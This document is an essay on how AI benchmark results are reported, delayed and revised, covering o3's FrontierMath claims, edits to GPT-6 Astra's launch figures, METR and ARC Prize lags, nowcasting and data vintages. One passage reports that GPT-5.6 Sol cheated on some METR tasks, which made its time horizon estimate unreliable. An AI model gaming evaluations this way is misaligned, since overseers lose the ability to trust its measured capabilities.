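When OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024, its research chief Mark Chen said the model could solve over 25% of FrontierMath "in aggressive test-time compute settings". He said every model then available scored below 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and on 18 April Epoch AI published a score of about 10% for the released model (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3*).

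OpenAI's and Epoch AI's tests of o3 differed in the model version, the amount of computation and the set of problems. OpenAI's test used 180 problems and Epoch AI's used 290, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprint of a TechCrunch report. The report also cites ARC Prize and an OpenAI employee, Wenda Zhou, both of whom said the released o3 differed from the December version. ARC Prize found the same pattern on its own benchmark, where the released model did much worse than the preview, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured*.

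The change of problems probably can't explain the whole drop. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 solved. If the larger set included those 45 and the released model had solved only them, it would still have scored 15.5%. At least some of the remaining gap must then come from the model or the computation it used. Chen had mentioned the computation, but people can easily leave that detail out when they copy "25%" into a table.

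The claim would also have hidden later progress. In Epoch AI's April results, OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, at 15% to 19%. An analyst who had recorded 25% for December would have seen no advance in the frontier, while one using only Epoch AI's results would have seen it rise from about 2% to at least 15%.

### Astra's launch scores

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how quickly a developer's figures can change. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement page with the version online the next day.

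| Measure and model | First copy | Later that afternoon | Next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 97.6% | 97.6% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78.0% | 83.0% |

On FrontierMath, Astra's lead over Anthropic's model rose from 9.8 to 19.6 points within about three hours and then fell to 14.6, though Astra's score never changed. Some revisions went against OpenAI, such as those that raised two Anthropic models' scores on a healthcare test by about 2 points each.

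OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few points with the exact model version, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would reflect its best estimate. It said GPT-5.6 Sol's score on an internal cybersecurity test had gone from 5.5% to 11.5% because the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy. OpenAI said it was looking into restoring the lower figure.

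Outsiders can't check the hallucination rates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers who also worked on *Evaluation Cards*, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation didn't even include the number of test questions.

### Leaving out weak results

A series can mislead even if every developer's score in it is correct. Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* notes that developers have dozens of benchmarks to choose from, so they can publish results from the ones that make their model look good. Rerunning the published tests would not reveal this selection, because it would confirm the scores.

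In an invented example, a developer publishes all five scores for a model it released in March but only the top three for one it released in September.

| Benchmark | March model | September model | Published for September model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 70% | 75% | Yes |
| Coding | 60% | 66% | Yes |
| Mathematics | 50% | 52% | Yes |
| Images | 40% | 37% | No |
| Long documents | 30% | 30% | No |
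| Average of all five | 50% | 52% | |
| Average of published scores | 50% | 64.3% | |

The true average rose by 2 points, but the published average rose by 14.3. Comparing only the three benchmarks with scores for both models reduces the apparent gain to 4.3 points. This is still more than double the true gain, because the developer left out the tests on which the new model scored the same or worse.

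An index that adjusts for each benchmark's difficulty, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, would also avoid most of the error, because a missing score on a hard test doesn't by itself raise a model's estimated ability. The estimate is still too high if developers omit the tests on which a model does worse than expected from its other scores.

The frontier on a single benchmark, meaning the highest score reported so far, is less vulnerable to selective reporting. It stays the same if a developer withholds a score because it falls short of the record.

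A benchmark score may be missing because the developer never ran the test or because it didn't publish the result. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no GPQA Diamond scores for the Indian models Param2 and Krutrim-2, although several comparable models from other countries have them. The public record doesn't show which explanation applies to them. An analyst can reduce this problem by choosing a fixed list of benchmarks before a model is released and marking every missing score.

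### When a provisional score is better than a blank

A developer's score is a reasonable temporary entry if it comes from the released model, on the same benchmark version as the rest of the series, with a similar harness and level of effort. GPQA Diamond scores often meet these conditions. OpenAI's December figure for o3 didn't, because it came from an unreleased model that used an unusually large amount of computation.

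The choice between a developer's claim and the last official score also depends on how outdated that score is. Suppose the official record is 60%, and a developer claims 75% for a new model whose true score is 70%. The old record is 10 points too low and the claim is 5 points too high, so the claim is the better estimate of the frontier. With o3, the earlier record of about 2% was closer, at 8 points below the released model's score, while the claim was about 15 points above it.

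A provisional score that is accurate enough for a table can still distort a trend. If official results rise from 40% to 60% in a year, the gain is 20 points. If the last result is instead a developer's score that is 5 points too high, the gain becomes 25 points, and progress looks 25% faster. The distortion comes from mixing sources, because an error shared by every score would cancel out. It always affects the newest part of the chart, where readers look for an acceleration. As with community submissions, the analyst can plot developers' scores as separate, labelled points and fit the trend to the official results alone.

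When the official score arrives, the analyst should use it to replace the provisional one on the chart but keep both in the data. After a year or two, the pairs will show how much developers' scores on that benchmark tend to differ from the official ones. This would give a better margin of error than an average over 15 different benchmarks.

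## How long does a result take to appear?

A benchmark result can appear on the day a model comes out, months later, or not at all. For nine models that METR added to its log in 2025 and early 2026, the median lag between release and posted result was 36 days. ARC Prize has been faster in the few cases with clear dates. Delays can also occur before and after this period, since a developer may finish a model long before releasing it, and a posted score may take months to reach a published study.

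### Six stages

| Stage | Begins with | Ends with | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back | Finished model | Public release | The release date |
| Access | Public release | Operator can use the model | Usually nothing |
| Testing | Access | Completed runs | At most a typical duration |
| Review | Completed runs | Posted score | The posting date, if the operator keeps a log |
| Collection | Posted score | Entry in a database | The date of entry, if the database records it |
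| Reporting | Entry in a database | Study, article or yearly report | The publication date |

The reporting lag includes the time spent getting access, testing and reviewing the result. Outsiders can usually see only when the lag begins and ends. If a score appears 40 days after a release, they can't tell whether the operator waited 30 days for access and tested for 10, or had access immediately and tested for all 40.

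Developers have commercial reasons to hide what happens before a release. When METR assessed Anthropic's internal use of AI in October 2026, Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Even posting dates can be hard to find. The dates in ARC Prize's list of results seem to follow model releases, not when scores went online. The problem is clearer on an unofficial site, AI Stats. Its *ARC-AGI-2* page says a score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was "reported" on 24 February 2025, but ARC Prize didn't announce the benchmark until 24 March. The site had evidently entered the model's release date. Anyone who calculated reporting lags from such dates would get about zero for every model.

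### Twelve models with dates

Five of the release dates in the table below come from AI Stats, and the other models have launch dates instead. METR's dates come from its update log. "By" marks the date of an ARC Prize blog post that discusses the result, though the result may have been online earlier.

| Model | Released | First developer score | ARC Prize result | METR result | METR's lag in days |
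|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | Release day | Missing | 6 Mar 2025 | 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 Feb 2025 | Release day | Missing | 4 Apr 2025 | 39 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | Dec 2024 | By 22 Apr 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | Release day | Missing | 6 Aug 2025 | −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | Release day | Missing | 30 Sep 2025 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | Release day | By 5 Dec 2025 | 19 Dec 2025 | 25 |
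| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | Release day | Missing | 4 Feb 2026 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | Release day | Missing | 15 Apr 2026 | 55 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | Release day | Missing | 10 Apr 2026 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | Release day | By 1 May 2026 | None by 2 Sep 2026 | More than 132 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | Missing | 24 Jul 2026 | None by 2 Sep 2026 | More than 40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | Release day | 3 Sep 2026 | By 20 Nov 2026 (press report) | At most 78 |

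The nine exact lags for METR run from −1 to 55 days, with a median of 36. METR's log lists o3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 within a day of release, and the other six models 25 to 55 days after it. With so few models, the median depends heavily on which ones the table includes. METR's log also lists Grok 4 (11 days after release), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (0), Gemini 3 Pro (77) and Claude Opus 4.6 (15). Adding these four lowers the median to 25 days and raises the maximum to 77.

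The median also leaves out models for which METR had not posted a result. On 2 September, GPT-5.5 had been public for 132 days and Claude Opus 5 for 40, and neither had a time horizon in the log. Both lags were therefore longer than 39 days, so including them raises the table's median from 36 to 39 days, whatever their exact lengths.

Some of METR's dates may be off by a few days. METR's page went live on 6 February 2026, so entries with earlier dates describe additions made before the page existed. The GPT-5 entry is dated one day before the model's release, so it may record when staff prepared the result rather than when the public could read it.

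The table has only five dated results from ARC Prize, and three of the dates are upper limits, so a median would not be useful. The lag was zero days for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, at most 6 days for o3, at most 8 for GPT-5.5 and at most 11 for Claude Opus 4.5. Epoch AI has a clear date only for o3, whose FrontierMath score it posted two days after release. The other eleven dates are missing.

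### GPT-6 Astra: scored on launch day

OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected organisations on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize published its results for the model the same day, as TNW reported. The twelve runs cost about $358,500. By then, ARC Prize had also compared how many actions Astra and people needed on each level, studied the notes Astra wrote during games, and tested it in a third harness that let it run its own code. Five people had reviewed the post presenting the results.

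All this must have taken more than a day. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize on the results, so OpenAI must have given ARC Prize access before the release. How long ARC Prize had access is not public.

The lag depends on what counts as the release. ChatGPT subscribers and OpenAI API customers were due to get Astra over the following days. If the release is the day ordinary customers could first use the model, the lag was negative, because the result appeared before then.

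### Claude Mythos Preview: tested in March, posted in May

METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 but did not add the result to the log until 8 May, at least 38 days later.

Poleg's chart arranges METR's results by release date, and the latest release date is in April 2026. The model released then is almost certainly Mythos Preview, because the other models METR added that spring came out in February and March. METR therefore reported its result 8 to 37 days after the release, although it had tested the model before the release.

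METR described the estimate as "the upper end of what we can measure without new tasks", according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. On the day it added the model, METR also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. The log doesn't record whether this limit caused the delay.

### How early access shortens the lag

Early access lets an operator start testing before the model's release, which is when the reporting lag begins. Suppose an operator gets a model 21 days before release, tests it for 14 days and reviews the results for 5. The score is ready two days before release, and the operator can post it on release day. If the operator instead gets access at release and does the same work, the score appears 19 days after release.

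METR tested GPT-5 in this way, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). Its policy is to wait until a model is public before posting a time horizon, so the lag should normally not be negative. Negative lags arise mainly when a model has more than one plausible release date. For example, METR published a report on GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, but ARC Prize's list gives 9 July for that model. If 9 July was the general release, METR's report came out 13 days before it.

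A score can also appear before a model's release because it belongs to a different version. OpenAI announced results for o3 about four months before releasing the model, and the released version did much worse. So a lag of minus four months would not mean that the public learned early how good the released o3 was.

A developer can influence how soon its models enter a trend series by giving benchmark operators early access. If one company gives three weeks of early access and another gives none, the first company's models will appear sooner and may seem to lead until the other company's results arrive.

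### Why METR's log stopped in May

METR's tasks had become too short for the newest models. According to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026), most of the tasks used to estimate the original time horizons took people 8 hours or less. METR enlarged the set in January 2026, but Metavert reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer.

Five tasks are too few to show how often a model succeeds on work of that length. Solving four of them instead of three raises a model's success rate from 60% to 80%. Running each task six times, as METR does, reduces the effect of luck in individual attempts but doesn't show how the model would do on other long tasks. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the task length at which its fitted success rate drops to 50% is longer than any task tested, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

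GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks. Its time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, about 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Metavert reports that METR considered none of these figures robust. The log doesn't include the figures, so a model may be missing from it even after METR has tested the model and published a report.

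New tasks take time to build because METR needs to know how long people take to do them. For most tasks, it pays skilled people to try them and averages the times of those who succeed. Having three people attempt each of 20 new 40-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours of skilled work, even if every attempt succeeded.

By 2 September, METR had added nothing to the log for 117 days. Kinniment and colleagues warn in the title of their 20 November update that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information's report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. That is well above the old limit of 16 hours, but the figure is second-hand and has no confidence interval.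 If the report is right, Astra's METR result appeared at most 78 days after its ARC Prize scores.

ARC Prize's list also has long gaps. As of 22 November, it had no ARC-AGI-3 score for Claude Fable 5 (dated 9 June on the list) or Claude Opus 5.5 (dated 22 September). Both models have scores on the two older benchmarks, and the list gives no reason for the missing ARC-AGI-3 scores.

### Good reasons to wait

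A fast result can be wrong for reasons unrelated to the model. METR's roughly 1,000 runs per model should take about a day, but they take longer because the software that runs the tasks breaks or a task needs fixing, and staff have to restart some runs. They also check whether the model had a large enough token budget. Human review of suspicious runs adds more time. Testing an unreleased model takes extra work because METR has to set up access controls and deal with unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's interface.

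The companies that host open-weight models cause further delays. Epoch AI found that some hosts cut answers off at a lower length limit than advertised, and that a few requests ran past a ten-minute time limit. Occasionally a model repeated part of its answer until it reached the length limit. Hosts fix such faults over time, so later tests are more reliable. Epoch AI says evaluators often try to reproduce a known score with different hosts before trusting a host, and calls this a main reason testing open models takes so long.

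Failed requests can distort a model's score enough to matter. If a model would answer 80% of questions correctly but 10% of the requests fail, its score falls to 72% when the operator counts each failure as a wrong answer. If the operator posts this score on release day and corrects it two weeks later, the model looks 8 points worse than it is for those two weeks. Leaving out the failed questions can instead inflate the score if those questions are harder than the rest. OpenAI, for example, ran o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems because of technical difficulties.

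A figure can still change months after it appears. METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR changed its task set in January 2026, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). GPT-5 had already been in the log for more than five months.

Operators can avoid some of the delay by posting partial results with a clear label. ARC Prize did this on the day Claude Opus 5 was released, when it posted an ARC-AGI-3 score for a single effort level. ARC Prize also uses a "preview" label to warn readers that a result may rest on incomplete testing. This works well if readers keep the label when they copy the number.

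### The longer delay in academic papers

Academic studies add further delay because researchers often test models that are no longer the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far behind these models were. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers dated from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. Of 112,303 candidates, 18,574 tested a named model on a task in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning. A language model extracted the details from the titles and abstracts.

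For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor took the strongest model it had tested and looked up that model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They subtracted this from the score of the best model publicly available when the tests took place:

gap = score of the best available model − score of the paper's strongest model

The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores 142.0 on the index and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9, a difference of 7.9 points. The gap grew by about 4.07 points a year (95% confidence interval: 3.75 to 4.45).

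The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test dates. Only 18.4% of the papers with usable full text state a test date, so Gringras and Salahshoor assumed one for most of the others. If an assumed date is too late, the comparison includes models that didn't exist during the tests, which makes the gap too large. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median gap was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure.

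Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the index rose by about 0.9 points a month between them. At that pace, the headline gap equals roughly 12 months of progress, and the gap for papers with stated dates equals roughly four. Wrong dates would have to be about eight months too late on average to explain the whole difference. The difference could also arise because researchers who record their test dates tend to choose newer models. The four-month figure is better evidence for the papers it covers, but those papers may not be typical.

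Only part of the gap comes from delay. Some researchers choose a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. A growing gap also doesn't prove that researchers have become slower, because a constant delay of six months produces a larger gap in points if AI improves faster. However, Gringras and Salahshoor cite a separate study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues, which covered 11,628 database entries for publications on language models in medicine. That study measured the delay in time and found that the delay was also growing.

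Gringras and Salahshoor estimate, from a sample of records outside their collection, that their search found about 60% of the relevant papers from 2023 onwards in two large topic areas. The models tested in the missed papers seemed somewhat further from the frontier, though this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Readers of these papers face a longer delay than the gap suggests, because the gap doesn't include the time between testing and publication. A study that tests a model four months behind the frontier and is published a year after the test describes the frontier as it stood 16 months before publication. The abstract may not make this clear. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested. They did not repeat any of the tests with newer models, so they can't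 say how many of those conclusions would change.

### Yearly reports

Yearly reports such as Stanford HAI's AI Index are slower still. If a report covers results up to 31 December and comes out on 15 April, its newest result is three and a half months old on publication and fifteen and a half months old the day before the next edition. In fifteen and a half months, the longest time horizon grows almost fifteenfold if it doubles every four months.

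The delay helps anyone comparing past years. By mid-April, operators have had 105 days to post results for models released in December, longer than any completed lag in METR's log for the models above. A yearly report is a poor guide to what current models can do, but its figures for the previous year are less likely to change than those on a chart from early January.

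## What does reporting lag do to an estimated trend?

Reporting lag temporarily hides the newest models from a trend series. If the analyst dates results by when they were posted, a lag that changes over time also makes progress look faster or slower than it is. Dating results by model release avoids this error but leaves the last few months of the chart incomplete.

### How far the posted record trails the frontier

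Suppose the longest time horizon among released models doubles every D months, and every result appears L months after the model's release. The newest posted result then describes the frontier as it stood L months ago, so

released frontier ÷ posted frontier = 2^(L/D)

If horizons double every 4 months and results are posted 2 months after a model's release, the longest horizon among released models is 2^0.5, or about 1.41, times the longest posted horizon. For example, if the longest posted horizon is 10 hours, the longest among released models is about 14 hours.

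| Lag | Ratio if horizons double every 4 months | Ratio if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.19 | 1.10 |
| 2 months | 1.41 | 1.22 |
| 3 months | 1.68 | 1.35 |
| 6 months | 2.83 | 1.81 |

A given lag hides more progress when the frontier rises faster. If an index rises by the same number of points each month, the hidden progress is the lag in months multiplied by the monthly gain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* put the frontier's rise at 0.55 units a year, so a two-month lag would hide about 0.09 units. These figures are averages, because the real frontier rises in steps when new models come out.

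### Dating results by posting

A constant lag doesn't change the slope of a chart that uses posting dates. On a logarithmic scale, the posted frontier at time t is

log₂(posted frontier) = log₂(F₀) + t/D − L/D

where F₀ is the released frontier at time zero. The lag appears only in the last term, which stays the same as long as L does. The whole line moves to the right by L months, and the doubling time remains D. A forecast of when models will reach a particular horizon still comes out L months late.

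A growing lag flattens the estimated trend, and a shrinking lag steepens it. Suppose the newest posted result describes the frontier of one month ago at the start of a year and the frontier of three months ago at the end. The chart shows 10 months of progress over 12 months, so a true doubling time of 4 months appears to be 4 × 12/10 = 4.8 months. If the lag instead shrinks from three months to one, the chart shows 14 months of progress over 12 months, and the doubling time appears to be 3.4 months.

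METR's chart avoids this problem by using release dates, but we can use METR's update log to calculate how posting dates would have changed the trend. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 were released 164 days apart, but their log entries are only 124 days apart because the lag had shrunk from 39 days to about zero. Claude Opus 4.6 was released 182 days after GPT-5, but their log entries are 198 days apart. If horizons had doubled every four months throughout, a chart by posting date would have shown a false slowdown, with a doubling time of 3.0 months in the first period and 4.4 months in the second.

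Irregular lags also flatten a line fitted through all the results, even if the average lag stays the same, because they scatter the points sideways. When the lags are unrelated to the release dates, the fitted slope shrinks on average by a factor of about

V / (V + v)

where V is the variance of the release dates and v is the variance of the lags. For 13 METR results from 2025 and early 2026 with clear release dates, the lags have a standard deviation of about 26 days. With that much scatter, a four-month doubling time would read as about 4.2 months in a series covering one year and about 5 months in a series covering six months.

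### The unfinished quarter

Even with release dates, an analyst can't plot scores that nobody has posted yet. Statisticians call it right truncation when recent events are missing from a dataset because nobody has reported them yet.

If each model's result has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of the quarter, regardless of its score, the quarter's best result will be missing at that point 30% of the time. Testing more models doesn't change this, because whichever result is best still has a 30% chance of being late.

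In an invented example, the longest horizon at the end of one quarter is 6 hours. Three models come out in the next quarter, with true horizons of 10, 8 and 7 hours. On the last day of that quarter, an analyst will see one of four values:

| Best result posted so far | Probability | Apparent doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 70% | 4.1 months |
| 8 hours | 21% | 7.2 months |
| 7 hours | 6.3% | 13.5 months |
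| None, so 6 hours carried forward | 2.7% | No growth |

A late result can make progress look slower than it was but never faster, so the newest quarter tends to look like a slowdown even when the pace is steady.

The risk is greater if operators post the strongest models' results last. This could happen because measuring those models requires longer tasks, or because unexpectedly high scores take longer to review. If the chance of the best model's result arriving in time fell to 50%, the example would show a false slowdown half the time. Early access can have the opposite effect, since a developer may arrange it mainly for its flagship models.

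Reporting lag distorts a fitted trend more when the series is short. Suppose horizons double every four months, but the latest quarterly value is 8 hours instead of 10 because of reporting lag. A line through four quarterly values then gives a doubling time of 4.6 months, while a line through twelve gives 4.1. Short series are also the ones people use to look for a recent change of pace.

An analyst can reduce the problem by ending the fit early. The longest lag among the 13 METR results is 77 days, so leaving out models from the last 77 days would remove most of the incomplete period. But the chart would then omit the most recent growth, which is about 1.55-fold over 77 days at a four-month doubling time.

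### Can nowcasting fill the gap?

Epidemiologists have the same problem with case counts. People who fall ill this week may not appear in the official figures for some time, so a chart of the raw counts can fall at the end even while an outbreak is growing. Nowcasting uses the reports received so far to estimate how many events have already happened.

The usual starting point is a reporting triangle, a table that sorts events by when they happened and how long their reports took. In this invented example, a health agency counts hospital admissions at the end of April:

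| Month of admission | Reported the same month | One month later | Two months later | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 |
| February | 66 | 33 | 11 | 110 |
| March | 72 | 36 | Not yet known | 108 |
| April | 78 | Not yet known | Not yet known | 78 |

The totals so far suggest that admissions peaked in February and then fell sharply. January and February are complete, however, and they show how long reports take: 60% arrive in the same month, and 90% arrive by the end of the next. The agency can divide each incomplete total by the share it expects to have received:

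- March: 108 / 0.9 = 120
- April: 78 / 0.6 = 130

Actual admissions have risen by 10 a month. If the agency knows the delay shares well, the April estimate has a standard error of about 9 admissions, or 7% of the estimate.

The same calculation works badly when there are only a few models. If an operator has posted three results and usually posts 60% of its results by this point, the estimate is five models in total, with a standard error of almost two.

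A frontier chart plots the highest score, so estimating how many results are missing isn't enough to correct it. Suppose five equally promising models are released, three have reported scores, and scores vary between models with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of all five will be 3.2 points above the best of the three on average. But adding 3.2 points to the chart would almost always be wrong, because there is a 60% chance that the best model is already on the chart and no correction is needed. In the other 40% of cases, the right correction averages about 8 points.

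Nowcasting also needs a stable pattern of delays, which is hard to establish from so few results. Seven of the 13 METR results appeared within 30 days of the model's release, but with a sample this small, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 29% to 77%. The pattern also seems to have changed. All three models released between July and September 2025 had results within 30 days, compared with one of the three released between January and March 2026.

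Some results never arrive. METR says it may skip certain releases, so an analyst who sees no score after three months can't tell whether to keep waiting. The reporting triangle works for hospital admissions because hospitals eventually report nearly all of them.

For most benchmarks, a better option is to call the posted frontier a minimum and name the released models that still lack scores, as METR does for a few. Even that minimum can be too high if the operator later revises its scores downwards.

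### Revisions and vintages

Economists have long dealt with revisions, because statistical offices correct their early estimates of output for years. *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (Croushore and Stark, 2001) compiles successive versions of US economic data, including figures that later turned out to be wrong.

Conclusions can depend on which version of the data is used. *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data* (Orphanides, 2001) applied a well-known formula for setting interest rates to the figures that US policymakers had at the time. The resulting recommendations differed considerably from those based on revised figures. A policy that looks mistaken in the revised data may therefore have been reasonable given what policymakers knew when they set it.

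Benchmark series have the same problem, and their revisions can be large compared with a few months of progress.

### METR's correction of March 2026

METR's correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed the slope of its trend. METR explains that its software had been penalising steep success curves, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow.

Most of the tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon. A shallower curve that still fits the high success rates on those tasks falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and the estimate is too short. The mistake therefore raised the recent end of the trend and lowered the early end.

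Suppose the old figures show a doubling time of 4 months over one year. If the correction cuts the last horizon by 20% and leaves the first unchanged, the doubling time becomes 4.5 months. Over two years, the same cut raises it only to 4.2 months.

Mixing estimates from before and after a correction creates a different error. A model with a corrected horizon of 12 hours could have been listed at up to 15 hours before the fix. If an analyst kept an old figure of 15 hours for that model and then added a new model with a corrected horizon of 15 hours, the chart would show no progress, although the new model's horizon was 25% longer.

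More revisions may follow, and most of the alternatives METR tried would lower the 50% horizons of the newest models. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers them by up to 35%. Excluding publicly available tasks reduces Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, though most models change by only 5 to 10%. METR also suspects that errors in the human working times inflate the longest horizons, perhaps enough to justify lowering them by about 30%, but it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. These results mostly fall within METR's published confidence intervals, which are very wide.

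### The rescoring of ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize changed the scoring of ARC-AGI-3 less than three weeks after launch. On each level, the benchmark compares the number of actions an AI takes with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

The baseline was originally the second-best human result on that level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that a player's lucky early choice could make this baseline too strict, so ARC Prize replaced it with the median result. If the second-best player took 10 actions, the median player took 15 and the AI took 100, the AI's score on that level rises from 1% to 2.25%. ARC Prize also raised the limit on each level from 100% to 115% of human efficiency, so that a very good result on one level could make up for a weaker result on another.

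ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates both changes to 14 April. The technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives different scores for the same four models in its March and April versions:

| Model | March version | April version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.26% | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.00% | 0.10% |

The best score rose from 0.37% to 0.50%, and Anthropic's model took the lead from Google's. The two rule changes can't explain the whole table, because GPT-5.4's score fell and neither change can lower the score of an unchanged run. ARC Prize must have changed something else, perhaps by running the models again or altering some games. It released new versions of 15 of the 25 public games on 14 April, but the official scores come from unpublished games.

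A later result shows how the rescoring could mislead an analyst. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5, which would be a new record against the March figures but is below the rescored 0.50% for Opus 4.6. The launch announcement (ARC Prize, 2026) gives a third possible starting point, 0.26% for frontier AI. An analyst who compared that figure with the revised paper's 0.50% would conclude that the frontier score had nearly doubled in a month.

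These differences are negligible on a linear scale next to the 30% that Claude Opus 5 scored in July, but they matter on a logarithmic chart or in a news story about which company holds the record.

### Re-estimating the Epoch index

Old values in the Epoch Capabilities Index can change even if nobody corrects a mistake or retests a model. Epoch AI estimates all the model capabilities and benchmark difficulties together, so each new benchmark score can change the existing estimates.

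Suppose an old model has been tested on only one benchmark, a hard one, and scored 50%. Its estimated capability therefore equals the benchmark's estimated difficulty, which is initially 2. Later, a newer model scores higher on that benchmark than its other results would predict. The statistical model accounts for this partly by lowering the benchmark's estimated difficulty, which also lowers the old model's estimated capability.

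The inputs change too, as Epoch AI adds benchmarks and models. Epoch AI uses each model's highest score, so a later run at higher effort can raise an old model's value. METR's horizons are among the inputs, so a correction by METR can change the index and may affect the values of models METR never tested.

The rule that a model needs at least four scores adds its own delay. Suppose six operators test every model, and each takes between zero and three months to report a score, with every delay in that range equally likely. The first score arrives after about 13 days on average, but the fourth takes about 52. The model then enters the index at its release date, which changes a part of the chart that may have looked finished.

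*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* notes that separate fits are hard to compare because the data alone don't fix the scale. One solution is to measure progress against the gap between two models that appear in both vintages. In the original analysis, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a gap of 1.05 units. The frontier's estimated pace of 0.55 units a year was about half that gap per year. If a later vintage gives a different fraction for the same period, the estimated pace has changed, not just the scale.

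### What dated snapshots make it possible to test

An analyst who saves a copy of a series every month can find out why its trend changed. Suppose the January copy gives a doubling time of 4.0 months and the April copy gives 4.6. The analyst can fit a new line to the April values, using only the models already in the January copy. If the result is 4.5 months, most of the change came from revisions rather than new models.

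The copies also show how much a typical score changes in its first six months and whether revisions tend to go up or down. These figures would give a realistic margin of error for the newest point on the chart. If an operator doesn't publish posting dates, the first copy that contains a score narrows its posting date to within a month.

A fair test of a forecasting method needs a snapshot of the data as it stood at the time of the forecast. Cutting today's series off at September 2024 isn't enough, because the earlier values may depend on scores and corrections that came later. Costa recommends testing forecasts against frozen data, and his own record, frozen on 12 August 2026, has separate dates for releases, results, revisions and corrections.

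Snapshots could also test methods for detecting an acceleration. In simulations for *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a method based on the index usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, provided that all models sped up and the data were only moderately noisy. With a two-month reporting lag, the same data would arrive four to five months after the change. On average, the method also raised false alarms in 38% of simulated series with no acceleration.

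On real data, the method showed the frontier rising 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. The finished series doesn't show when this acceleration could first have been detected. With monthly copies of the series from 2024 and 2025, an analyst could run the method on each copy, find the first that triggered an alarm, and check whether later data confirmed the acceleration.

Outsiders can still rebuild some missing vintages. METR publishes its raw data and analysis code and has disclosed the penalty setting it used before March 2026, so others can recalculate the old horizons. For ARC-AGI-3, outsiders can look up the March scores but can't apply the March rule to newer models, because ARC Prize has released human results only for the public games.

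## Can forecasters rely on these series?

Forecasters extrapolate benchmark series to predict future results, and they use later results to decide whether a prediction came true. An error that is harmless for one purpose can matter a lot for the other. If all of METR's time horizons were 30% too long, the doubling time would still be right, but a model listed at 3 hours 6 minutes would really be at 2 hours 23 minutes, and anyone who had bet that a model would reach three hours would have won by mistake. A result that arrives three months late barely affects a trend line covering six years, but it can decide a bet that closes on 31 December.

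### The survey of April and May 2026

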